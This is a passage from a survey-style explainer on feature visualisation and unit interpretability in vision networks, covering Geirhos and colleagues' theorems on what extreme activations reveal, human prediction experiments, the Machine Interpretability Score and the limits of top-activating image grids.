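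In VITAL, Görgün and colleagues match the statistics of real images instead of maximising activation. They take these statistics from 50 photographs of a category or 50 image patches that strongly excite an inner unit. Their main results don't include the check, but they report a simpler test of whether the network assigns a picture to its intended category. They made three pictures per ImageNet category with each method, and the table gives the percentage that the network classified correctly.

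| Network | Fourier-based search | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.5 | 9.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 60.1 | 66.1 | – | 100.0 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 | 44.3 | – | 99.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 | 24.9 | – | 89.6 |

The Fourier-based search and MACO are both designed to maximise one category's score, yet on most of these networks another category usually scored higher. For example, ResNet-50 gave MACO's image for the Maltese dog category a probability of 0.41 for silky terrier and 0.20 for coral reef. Görgün and colleagues ran the older methods themselves, so their settings may account for some of the failures. DeepInversion, an older method that also matches statistics of real images inside the network, did as well as VITAL on the two networks where they tested it.

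Görgün and colleagues also examined activations in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer for five dog breeds. In a two-dimensional map of these activations, the Fourier-based pictures collapsed onto one point far from any photograph. The pictures from VITAL and DeepInversion fell among photographs of the right breed, although the researchers found it hard to recognise a dog in the DeepInversion pictures. A picture can therefore produce activations close to those of the right photographs and still be hard for a viewer to interpret.

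VITAL would probably do better on the check than ordinary visualisations, but this isn't certain because it matches the spread of values in each channel regardless of position, whereas the check compares activations position by position. Copying the activations of photographs also brings in whatever usually accompanies the thing the unit responds to. For inner units, VITAL counters this by weighting each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit. When Görgün and colleagues applied the same weighting to the category "agaric", a kind of mushroom, only the cap and its colour remained prominent. They describe this as a trade-off, because the whole mushroom is easier for people to recognise while the cap is closer to what the network uses.

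### What can a viewer infer from the extremes?

Better methods might fix the processing path without making the strongest input informative about other inputs. To study that problem separately, Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f. Its input x is a list of d pixel values between 0 and 1, and its activation f(x) also lies between 0 and 1. They assume an ideal visualisation method that returns

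Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

Φ(f) consists of the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, together with those two activations. A decoder D is any rule that uses Φ(f) to predict f(x) for every possible image x. It could be a computer program of any sophistication or a person judging from the pictures. It may use general knowledge about the kind of function f is, but no further measurements of f.

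This is generous to feature visualisation, because a real search may not reach the maximum. For 90 inner neurons of ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues compared MACO pictures with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. The AUC was 0.26, meaning that in a random pairing the MACO picture produced the higher activation only about a quarter of the time. Differences in the networks and search settings may explain why Borowski and colleagues measured tenfold activations instead.

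Proposition 1 describes how well a decoder can do without looking at the pictures. It always predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, and so is never wrong by more than half the range:

|f(x) − prediction| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

A clever decoder that also uses the pictures ought to do better. A pair of functions of a single pixel shows why it can't guarantee this. The graph of f₁ consists of straight lines through (0, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (1, 1), and the graph of f₂ consists of straight lines through (0, 0), (0.1, 0.9) and (1, 1). Both functions have their minimum of 0 at a black pixel and their maximum of 1 at a white pixel, so their visualisations are identical. For a mid-grey pixel, however,

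f₁(0.5) = 0.1 × 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.06

f₂(0.5) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.94

Grey hardly excites the first unit and excites the second almost fully. A decoder receives the same information about both, so it has to make the same prediction for both. The two activations differ by about 0.89, so whatever it predicts, it will be wrong by at least 0.44 for one of them. The difference stays at 0.89 all the way from x = 0.1 to x = 0.9, so the trouble isn't confined to one odd input. Nor are the functions exotic. Two neurons and a weighted sum are enough to compute f₁:

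f₁(x) ≈ 0.111 × max(0, x) + 8.889 × max(0, x − 0.9)

Theorem 1 generalises this. For every decoder and every neural-network function f, there is another neural-network function f′ with the same Φ for which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range at some input. The proof uses a slightly more extreme pair of functions. One stays at its minimum until halfway between x_min and x_max and then climbs, while the other reaches its maximum by the halfway point, so the two differ there by the full range. No decoder can therefore guarantee a smaller error than the constant guess of Proposition 1.

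Theorem 2 covers the much easier task of predicting only whether f(x) is closer to f_max or f_min, which is about the least someone would hope to learn from a picture of a unit. But unless the unit's activation is the same for all images, there is again an f′ with the same Φ for which the decoder gives the wrong answer at some input.

### Assumptions that would help

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis under successively stronger assumptions about f. In the table, "No" means the assumption does not guarantee reliable prediction.

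| What the viewer knows about f | Can Φ(f) predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Can Φ(f) show whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| A neural network computes it | No | No |
| A neural network computes it, and it minimises the average error on some data | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L (L-Lipschitz) | No | Only for small L |
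| It consists of flat or evenly sloping pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It never decreases, or never increases, as pixels get brighter (monotonic) | No | No |
| It never rises above a straight line between two points on its graph (convex) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
| It is affine and has only one pixel | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

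The last two rows are exceptions, but they have little practical use. A constant function gives the same output for every image, so there is nothing to predict. Two points are enough to determine a straight-line function only if the input is a single pixel, and real images have many.

Even for a weighted sum of two pixels, the strongest and weakest inputs may not determine the response to other images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the previous section's unit, 3x₁ − x₂, and a second unit, x₁ − 3x₂ + 2, both have a maximum of 3 at (1, 0) and a minimum of −1 at (0, 1). When both pixels are white, the first unit's activation is 2 and the second's is 0, on opposite sides of the midpoint of their range, 1. The previous section's search would have distinguished the units because it compared images of equal length instead of limiting each pixel separately. Its results would be about (0.95, −0.32)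 for the first and (0.32, −0.95) for the second, in proportion to their weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that constraints on the search could make affine functions predictable. This helps with units in the first layer, but deeper units are not simple weighted sums of pixels.

Convexity helps a little, because it rules out f₂ and may lower the unavoidable decoding error from a half to a quarter of the range. But f₁ and the straight line f(x) = x are both convex and have the same extremes. At x = 0.75 their activations are 0.08 and 0.75, so a viewer still can't tell from the extremes whether the activation is above or below the midpoint.

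A limit L on the slope can help more if it is small enough. For a single pixel x and activations that run from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, L = 1 allows only a straight line. With L = 1.5, the activation at x = 0.2 can be at most 0.3, so it must be closer to the minimum. At x = 0.5, it could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Once L is 2 or more, both functions in the proof of Theorem 1 satisfy the limit, and knowing the extremes no longer guarantees anything better than the constant guess.

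The viewer also has to know L, and for standard classifiers L is probably far too large. Suppose that inputs and activations both run from 0 to 1, and that changing each pixel by at most 4/255 could move a unit's activation by half its range, as an adversarial example might. L would then have to be at least about 32.

### Trained units and the worst case

The theorems prove that a misleading f′ exists, but not that training would ever produce it. The row for networks that minimise error is less restrictive than it sounds, because a function qualifies if it is the best predictor for any set of images and labels, including one invented for the proof. In the set used, the images are spread evenly over all possible inputs and the function itself generates the labels. ImageNet is nothing like this set, since most possible inputs look like noise.

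Geirhos and colleagues accept that their analysis is a worst case, but argue that their counterexamples can't be dismissed as oddities that training would avoid, because they are very simple functions and many similar ones exist. Finding out how often such functions occur would require a theory of what networks learn from realistic data, which they leave as an open problem.

The first function in the example is a reasonable sketch of a selective unit, since it stays low until the input is close to the ideal. The curve unit that Cammarata and colleagues studied was seldom active. If most trained units behave like this, viewers can generally expect little activation from any image that doesn't closely resemble the picture, though they would still have to know which kind of resemblance counts.

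One could also object that the argument applies to more than feature visualisation. If f could be any function, measuring it on a million photographs wouldn't guarantee its activation on the next one either. Geirhos and colleagues say that their results extend to top-activating dataset images. The theorems are therefore more a proof that every finite explanation depends on assumptions about the unit than a criticism of feature visualisation in particular.

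Still, the extremes are an especially poor choice of evidence. With L = 2 in the one-pixel case, knowing both extremes leaves f(0.5) anywhere between 0 and 1. If we then measure this one ordinary input and find that f(0.5) = 0.06, that value and the known maximum confine f(0.6) to between 0.20 and 0.26.

Evidence on how trained units behave is mixed. People do better than chance in the two-image prediction test, which the theorems allow because a viewer's expectations may happen to suit the units that training produces. Geirhos and colleagues also tested their theory's prediction that simpler units should be easier to interpret. For 84 units in InceptionV1, they started a search from each of 20 top-activating photographs and measured how sharply it changed direction. Units whose searches began in a straighter line were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between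 the angle of the turn and interpretability. The correlation weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a second measure, the distance of the whole search from a straight line, was essentially uncorrelated with interpretability (0.02). The result depends heavily on how they measured straightness, so they are right to call it preliminary.

Training can change how differently units respond to visualisations and photographs. Geirhos and colleagues found that the two produced more similar activations in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than in a standard network. Some units even responded slightly more strongly to a photograph than to the visualisation. That would make the strongest input closer to ordinary images, but it doesn't show that the unit responds in the same way to images that activate it only moderately. Visualisations of a network from an untrusted source may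 also be misleading, because someone with access to the network can alter it so that its visualisations change while its behaviour on ordinary images stays almost the same.

In a more recent argument against relying on the maximum, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that the peak of a distribution over images can be very unlike the images typically drawn from it. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet nearly every real sequence contains about 600 heads. An image has far more than 1,000 values, and a search for the single best image finds the equivalent of the all-heads sequence.

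Their alternative, EnergyDPS, partly avoids this problem by showing the viewer several sampled pictures instead of one extreme input. But a few samples are still limited evidence about an unknown function, and the main experiments' tests of activation, image quality and clarity don't establish that the network processes these pictures the way it processes photographs.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues want developers of new methods to run the path check and users to look at dataset images as well. In their ICML 2024 poster, they recommend using feature visualisation to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them.

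## Do the images help people predict what a unit responds to?

Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing a unit's extreme responses doesn't guarantee correct predictions about its other responses. Pictures may still help people predict the responses of units in trained networks. To test this, researchers show people pictures illustrating what a unit responds to and count how often they correctly predict its response to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* was the first study to do this for units in the middle of a network, using the two-image prediction test.

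### How the test works

The units in these experiments are mostly whole channels, and a channel's activation for an image is its average over all positions. A trial goes as follows:

1. The researchers run the network on a large set of photographs and rank them by the unit's activation.
2. They take one photograph from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom. These are the query images.
3. They show the participant the explanation, which consists of reference images. In the standard version, nine references with very high activations appear on one side of the screen and nine with very low activations on the other. The references are either other photographs from the two ends of the ranking or synthetic images.
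4. The participant picks the query image that they think activates the unit more, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.

The score is the proportion of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%. Participants don't need to know what a neural network is. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that a computer program had "favorite images" and asked which query image would be another favourite. They also ran trials without reference images, in which people scored close to 50%. The higher scores in the other trials therefore come from the references, not from something obvious about the query images.

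### Photographs against synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues ran two experiments on InceptionV1, with synthetic images made by the method from the 2017 Distill article. The first experiment used 45 units and had ten participants, all familiar with this type of network. The second used 80 units and had 23 participants, ten of them experts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, plus or minus two standard errors.

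| Experiment | Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine highest and nine lowest | 92 ± 2 | 82 ± 4 |
| Second | Nine highest and nine lowest | 91 ± 3 | 72 ± 4 |
| Second | One highest | 73 ± 4 | 64 ± 5 |

Synthetic images clearly helped, but photographs helped more. This surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included photographs only as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, people were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs when they answered correctly, and they were very confident much more often. In the second experiment, the score for synthetic images fell by ten percentage points while the score for photographs barely changed, so the often-quoted 82% depends a good deal on the units and people tested.

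Experts did no better than lay people. Participants did only slightly better on units that the researchers had hand-picked for their clear visualisations than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the suspicion that published visualisations look informative only because researchers choose the best ones, although the first experiment had just nine hand-picked units.

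Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and their average rating was neutral. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the query images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good reason to use photographs as queries, but it doesn't explain why photographs worked better as references. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, for example, its top-activating images will mostly show whole dogs, and a participant can match one dog to another without noticing the eyes. A synthetic image of an eye would then explain the unit more accurately but help the participant less.

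### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Covering part of the photograph and measuring the change in activation can show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the dog. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict this change. Supporters of feature visualisation had claimed that it isolates what causes a unit to respond, so it should help people make these predictions.

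Both query images in this experiment were copies of one photograph that strongly activated the unit. A uniformly coloured square of 90 × 90 pixels covered part of each copy. One copy had the square in the position that reduced the activation most, and the other had it in the position that left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more, and could no longer rely on a general resemblance between dogs.

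Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 323 crowd workers and analysed the answers of 50 in each of five conditions. Each person completed 18 main trials with units from InceptionV1. The two first authors also did all the trials, to estimate how accurate motivated experts could be. Chance accuracy was again 50%.

| Reference images | Crowd workers (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67 ± 4 | 69 ± 5 |
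| Nine photographs | 67 ± 3 | 73 ± 3 |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67 ± 3 | 68 ± 4 |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3 | 70 ± 4 |
| None | 60 ± 3 | 62 ± 3 |

The baseline is the bottom row, where people without any explanation were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they guessed that the unit responded to the main object and chose the copy where more of it was visible. Synthetic images and photographs each added 7 percentage points. Even the experts gained only 7 points from synthetic images and 11 from photographs.

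The lead that photographs had in the first test disappeared among the crowd workers. Photographs may have done well in that test partly because people could match whole scenes, which would fit this result, but the result doesn't prove it. With such small gains and margins of three or four points, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the two kinds of picture. It counts against the claim that synthetic images give people a special grasp of causes, since simple alternatives worked about as well.

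### Larger and newer models

All these results come from InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. There were reasons to hope that newer models would be easier to explain. Larger networks have more units, so they might not need to pack several features into each one. Models trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, so they might rely on features that people recognise.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet images and others on 400 million images from the web. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model, and about 30 people judged each unit. In total, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of these passed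 the quality checks.

With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every model. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers (ViTs), than on GoogLeNet. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret from photographs. With synthetic images, people tended to score lower on the more accurate models.

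The study could have missed small effects. Zimmermann and colleagues chose enough units to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two models, the smallest difference they considered relevant in practice. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit from scale than against a small one.

Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for all seven models that the researchers tested with both. They left out the two ViTs because they knew of no sound way to make synthetic images for them. An existing method produced readable images only by adding large amounts of noise, which they thought turned it into a random search for images that excite the unit.

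One of the seven networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. As earlier work had suggested, this training improved the visualisations. Synthetic images helped people significantly more with this network than with any other except GoogLeNet, but photographs still helped far more.

The synthetic images may have done poorly because of their settings, since researchers had tuned the standard method mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore set the length of the search and the variety of the pictures separately for each unit. They made the pictures as varied as possible while requiring each one to activate the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. This variety makes sense for polysemantic units, but it may have made the common theme harder to see in the pictures for other units.

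When people used photographs, their confident answers were more often correct than their hesitant ones for almost every model. With synthetic images, this was true for two models at most.

### When the test images are less extreme

The standard test is as easy as researchers can make it, so a score of 80% or 90% is less impressive than it sounds. Zimmermann and colleagues first prepared 20 trials per unit, using the 200 images with the highest activations and the 200 with the lowest. Each group is about 0.016% of ImageNet's training images, so the test leaves out nearly everything the network normally processes.

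Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated their experiment with less extreme query images for two models, a ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP's method. They kept the same reference images.

| Difficulty | Activation of the stronger query image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Among the highest in the dataset | About 80% with photographs, lower with synthetic images |
| Medium | 99th percentile | Sharp fall with photographs, close to 50% with synthetic images |
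| Hard | 95th percentile | Further fall with photographs, synthetic images not tested |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | Further fall with photographs, synthetic images not tested |

Only about 12,800 of ImageNet's training images activate a unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile. Yet synthetic images barely helped people tell that image from one near the other end of the ranking. How well people had done on the easy version also had little relation to how far a unit's score fell, so a unit that seems clear from its most extreme images may not be clear from less extreme ones.

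Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. If a unit responded very strongly to one kind of image and moderately to another, reference images drawn only from its strongest responses would never show the second kind. They plotted the activations of 15 units and found a single smooth peak for each, with no separate cluster at the top. They took this as a sign that the units treat strongly and moderately activating images similarly.

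This is weak support, because two unrelated kinds of image can produce overlapping activations that form one smooth peak. The 15 units also came from GoogLeNet, which wasn't one of the two networks in the harder test. Even if a unit did respond to something different at moderate levels, that would be a reason to distrust the pictures rather than the test. A better defence of the pictures is that the harder test also shrinks the gap between the two images' activations, so someone could know what a unit responds to and still misjudge which image contains more of it.

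### The Machine Interpretability Score

Tests with people are slow and expensive. By one estimate from the 2023 study, testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a calculation in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) depends on how similar the query images look to the reference images. Let E⁺ be the references with high activations and E⁻ those with low activations, and let q⁺ and q⁻ be the two query images. The function s(q, E) is the average similarity between a query and the images in a set. To compute similarity, Zimmermann and colleagues use DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of which images look alike. They then calculate

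Δ⁺ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ⁻ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

p = σ(α(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

Δ⁺ measures how much more the strongly activating query resembles the high references than the low ones, and Δ⁻ measures the same for the other query. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the difference between them into a probability p of choosing correctly. The MIS is the average of p over 20 trials for the same unit.

The constant α sets how quickly p moves away from 0.5. The paper gives α as 0.16, which can't be right for the formula as printed. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ is at most 4 and p could never exceed σ(0.64) ≈ 0.65. The published scores go up to 0.99, so presumably the calculation divides by 0.16 instead of multiplying by it. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.50 to the high references and 0.30 to the low ones, while q⁻ has 0.32 and 0.37. Then Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ = 0.20 + 0.05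 = 0.25, and p = σ(0.25/0.16) ≈ 0.83.

Zimmermann and colleagues used 5% of the units with human scores from 2023 to set α, then compared the MIS with the human scores. The correlation was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units. They estimate that even a perfect measure would reach just 0.82 for individual units, because each human score is based on only about 30 answers.

The figure of 0.98 is based on only 14 data points, several of which come from the same two models under different test settings. LPIPS, an older similarity measure, did equally well across models but reached only about 0.5 across units. The correlation of 0.80 across units is therefore much better evidence for the MIS than the 0.98 across models.

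They also used the MIS to predict how well people would do on units that nobody had tested. In GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on random units. The correlation between the MIS and the new human scores was 0.85.

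### What the score found in 835 models

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the MIS to examine more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that the same experiment with people would have cost over a billion dollars. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Much of the difference between models came from their worst units, since the best units scored about equally well in every model.

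More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. The 2023 study found that accuracy made no difference to the scores with photographs, but it tested only nine models, so its evidence is weaker. The correlation doesn't show that accuracy itself makes units harder to read, because the models also differed in architecture and training data.

Following one network through training gives a possible explanation. The average MIS of a ResNet-50 rose to about 0.93 during the first of 100 passes through ImageNet, then declined while accuracy kept improving. Zimmermann and colleagues hypothesise that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The images for units whose scores fell sharply are consistent with this.

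Within a network, deeper layers generally scored higher, except for dips near the start and at the end. Wider layers also scored higher, as superposition would predict, though width may correlate with other properties such as depth.

### Later measures and newer models

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses different automatic measures, which estimate how clear, similar and polysemantic a unit's example images would look to a person. In user studies, the measures often did better than the participants. Like the earlier studies, the paper reports lower interpretability for ViTs. Among convolutional networks, which include GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, it reports lower interpretability for smaller and less accurate models, whereas less accurate models tended to do better on the MIS. The two results may differ because clear example images don't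 necessarily let a viewer predict activations, or because the researchers chose different models.

The SemanticLens paper also reports that penalising models during training for having many active units improved interpretability overall. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had called for models designed to be interpretable, and this result suggests that such designs can work, at least by the measures used to judge them.

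Colin and Goetschalckx (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, again used human participants, this time to test more recent models. They compared two ViTs trained on labelled images with four foundation models (general-purpose models trained on very large datasets): DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. In one task, people predicted where in a new image a feature would respond. In the other, they described what the feature represented. Colin and Goetschalckx analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people.

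The foundation models were consistently harder to interpret than supervised models of the same size. Both tasks ranked the models similarly, so the finding doesn't depend on the choice of task. Interpretability also didn't correlate with performance on any benchmark Colin and Goetschalckx examined. This doesn't necessarily contradict the MIS result, because a correlation across six models has to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant, and a true correlation of −0.5 would usually fall short of that.

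By 2026, some researchers were also using language models as judges. In their clarity study, for example, Zhou and colleagues measured how closely human and AI raters' descriptions of the pictures agreed.

### Single neurons or directions

A low score could mean that the researchers chose the wrong thing to explain, such as a single neuron when the network uses a direction in activation space. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) compared neurons with directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories.

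They found their directions with K-means, which sorts images into groups with similar patterns of activation across the layer. The centre of each group serves as a direction. They scored each direction by taking its five top-activating images and measuring their similarity to one another with LPIPS. The 256 K-means directions scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons and the directions from the other methods tested, including an SAE.

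Klindt and colleagues then ran an automated version of the two-image prediction test. The directions were easier to predict than the neurons at every level of difficulty, including with images from the middle of the activation range. The advantage was largest when the test compared images only by colour and smaller when it compared them by category.

Klindt and colleagues used an automated test, rather than people, to judge these directions. They had checked the test against human answers about neurons, and the agreement reached an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agreement was good enough only in early layers, so they worked with one.

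K-means may also have had a built-in advantage. Images that score highly on a K-means direction tend to have similar patterns across many neurons, whereas images that strongly activate the same neuron need to share only one of the layer's 256 values. The K-means images are therefore more likely to look alike, whether or not the network uses that direction for anything. Klindt and colleagues found the same gap between neurons and directions in untrained networks, whose weights are random, so at least part of the advantage doesn't depend on anything the network has learned.

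Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the MIS to compare neurons with concepts from SAEs. They trained two types of SAE on one layer of GoogLeNet, with various sizes and settings, and found no systematic difference in score between the SAE concepts and the original units. They describe this as a first exploratory analysis. GoogLeNet's units already score higher than those of any other model in their survey, so SAEs have less room to improve on them.

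An SAE can also be useful without raising the average score. For example, Gorton's missing curve detectors would have been worth finding even if they were no easier to interpret than the known ones. These experiments give some support to the idea that a well-chosen direction can be clearer than a neuron, but they don't show that directions are generally easier for people to interpret, or that SAEs reliably find the clearer ones.

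### What a correct prediction proves

Someone can pass the two-image prediction test with the wrong idea of what a unit does. A participant who mistakes unit 379, the curve detector in InceptionV1, for a clock detector will correctly choose a clock over a photograph from the bottom of the ranking. The participant would be wrong only if the query images separated the two ideas, for example by pairing a square-rimmed clock with a curved object that isn't a clock.

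A participant may also succeed without understanding what excites the unit. If the references with low activations all show blue sky and one query image does too, the participant can answer correctly by choosing the other query image. Three participants in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues said the low-activation references were important to their decisions.

A unit can also score highly without having learned anything useful. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that even an untrained ResNet-50 had an average MIS above chance. Many of its units depended strongly on colour, which made their extreme images easy to tell apart.

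This matters more if developers begin to train models for high scores. The paper on the MIS warns that such models could score very well while remaining hard to understand, and that people might trust them too much. Training could raise a model's MIS by making the 200 images that activate each unit most strongly look alike, without changing how the unit responds to the other million or so. Including query images from the whole range of activations would make this harder, as would covering parts of images to test what causes the response.

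A low score shows only that people couldn't predict a unit's responses from a particular set of pictures. A better explanation might let them do so. Borowski and colleagues add that their test can't establish whether the pictures help with other tasks, such as comparing different networks.

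## What do the top-activating images leave out?

Each step in making an image grid discards some information about the unit. The photographs in the grid come from the very top of a ranking, which may be one reason people in the prediction tests did much worse on images ranked slightly lower.

### How researchers select a grid

Researchers usually make a grid in four steps:

1. Run the network on every image in a dataset and record the unit's activation at each position.
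2. Pool the positions, which means reducing them to one score per image, usually the highest activation or the average.
3. Sort the images by score.
4. Keep the first few, sometimes cropped to the area that excited the unit most.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* ranks images by a channel's highest activation, whereas Borowski and colleagues used the average in their tests with people. This choice can change which images appear in the grid. Suppose a channel has activations at 7 × 7 positions. One image gives it 9.8 at a single position and 0 at the other 48, so the maximum is 9.8 and the average is 0.2. Another image gives it 2 everywhere, so the maximum and average are both 2. The first image ranks higher by maximum and the second by average. Ranking by the maximum therefore favours small details that activate the channel strongly, while ranking by the average favours textures and backgrounds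 that fill the image.

An image grid shows the order of the activations but not their size, unless the researchers print the numbers. Nine images with activations near 10 look no different from nine whose activations fall from 10 to 3. Keeping only the top nine images discards the most, since they make up 0.0007% of ImageNet's training set.

Researchers still commonly use top-activating images. *NeuronEye* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, illustrates its units with top-activating patches and describes the patterns in them as semantically coherent. It masks the areas that didn't activate the unit, which restores the information about position that pooling removes, but the images still come from the top of the ranking.

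### An invented example

A unit might be active on 200 images in a dataset, with activations between 8 and 10 for 60 photographs of cats and between 5 and 7 for 140 photographs of cars. A grid of the top nine images would show only cats, and so would a grid of the top 25, because the first car is in 61st place. Yet cars are 70% of the images that activate the unit. If the cats average 9 and the cars 6, cars also account for 61% of the total activation (840 of 1,380).

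The grid correctly shows that cats excite this unit, but a viewer who takes any activation as a sign of a cat will be wrong 70% of the time.

Whether the cars matter to the network depends on what later layers do with the activation. If the next neuron subtracts 7.5 and sets negative results to zero, the cars have no effect on it, so the grid of cats describes the unit's role well. If the next neuron uses the activation unchanged, the grid leaves out most of what the unit contributes.

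### How much of a unit's effect comes from its top images?

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this for ResNet-50. They set the activation of one channel at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The loss is the error that training minimises, and it also depends on how confident the network is. They defined the channel's impact on an image x as

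I(x) = (ΔAcc(x) − ΔL(x)) / 2

where ΔAcc and ΔL are the differences that the channel makes to accuracy and loss on that image, as fractions of the network's totals. They then ranked the images by activation and calculated what share of the total impact, ignoring plus and minus signs, came from the top of the ranking. The table gives averages over channels.

| Top-activating images included | Share of all images | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block of layers | Share of impact, all channels |
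|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.74% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

An image in the top 15 has about nine times as much impact as an average one, but the 15 together account for only about 0.25% of the total impact. MILAN, an earlier method for describing neurons, uses only the top 15.

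Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the highest activations are not enough to explain a neuron faithfully. Their numbers alone don't prove this, because images with lower activations might show the same thing. A perfect dog detector's effect would be spread over thousands of dog images, and 15 of them could still explain it well. The measure also counts small changes in loss that never alter the network's answer. Finding out whether a grid misleads requires looking at the images with lower activations.

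### What weaker activations respond to

The standard example of a polysemantic unit is a neuron described by Olah and colleagues that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, Nguyen and colleagues had already noted in 2016 that some neurons in vision models seem to fire on unrelated concepts. A milder case is a multifaceted unit, which responds to related things that look different, such as the outside and the inside of a church. In both cases, a grid may show only the kind of image that activates the unit most.

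Oikarinen and Weng found a real unit much like the invented one. They divided the activations of neuron 136, in the last block of ResNet-50, into eight equally wide ranges and plotted which categories appeared in each. The highest activations came from snowmobiles, skis and other snow-related things, while lower ones came from dogs and similar animals. Older methods described the neuron only in terms of snow. The two roles may be related, since some dogs pull sleds, but photographs of skiers wouldn't lead anyone to expect a response to dogs. Neuron 140 was more consistent, responding to birds throughout, though to different kinds at different levels.

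The same two researchers had seen the problem in their earlier labelling method, *CLIP-Dissect* (2022). Its descriptions tended to fit the top 0.1% of images well, but the top 1% and 5% contained quite different things. This is less serious than it sounds, because each ImageNet category makes up only about 0.1% of the images. A unit that detected one category perfectly would run out of matching images at about that point. *CLIP-Dissect* similarly notes that complex concepts each have few images, and that colours stayed more consistent further down the ranking.

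A more systematic study is La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco's *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023). It builds on methods that compare a unit's activations with a dataset in which people have outlined and labelled objects, scenes and colours. The older methods looked only at the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and colleagues sorted all the non-zero activations of each unit into five ranges with K-means, and found the best description for each range separately. A description combines three labels with OR, AND or AND NOT. Its score is the overlap between the labelled area and the active area, divided by the area that either one covers:

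IoU = |active ∩ labelled| / |active ∪ labelled|

In the last layer of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, they found that some units' responses became more specific as activation rose. Unit 455, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Unit 368 had unrelated descriptions in different activation ranges, including a windmill, a closet and an amusement park.

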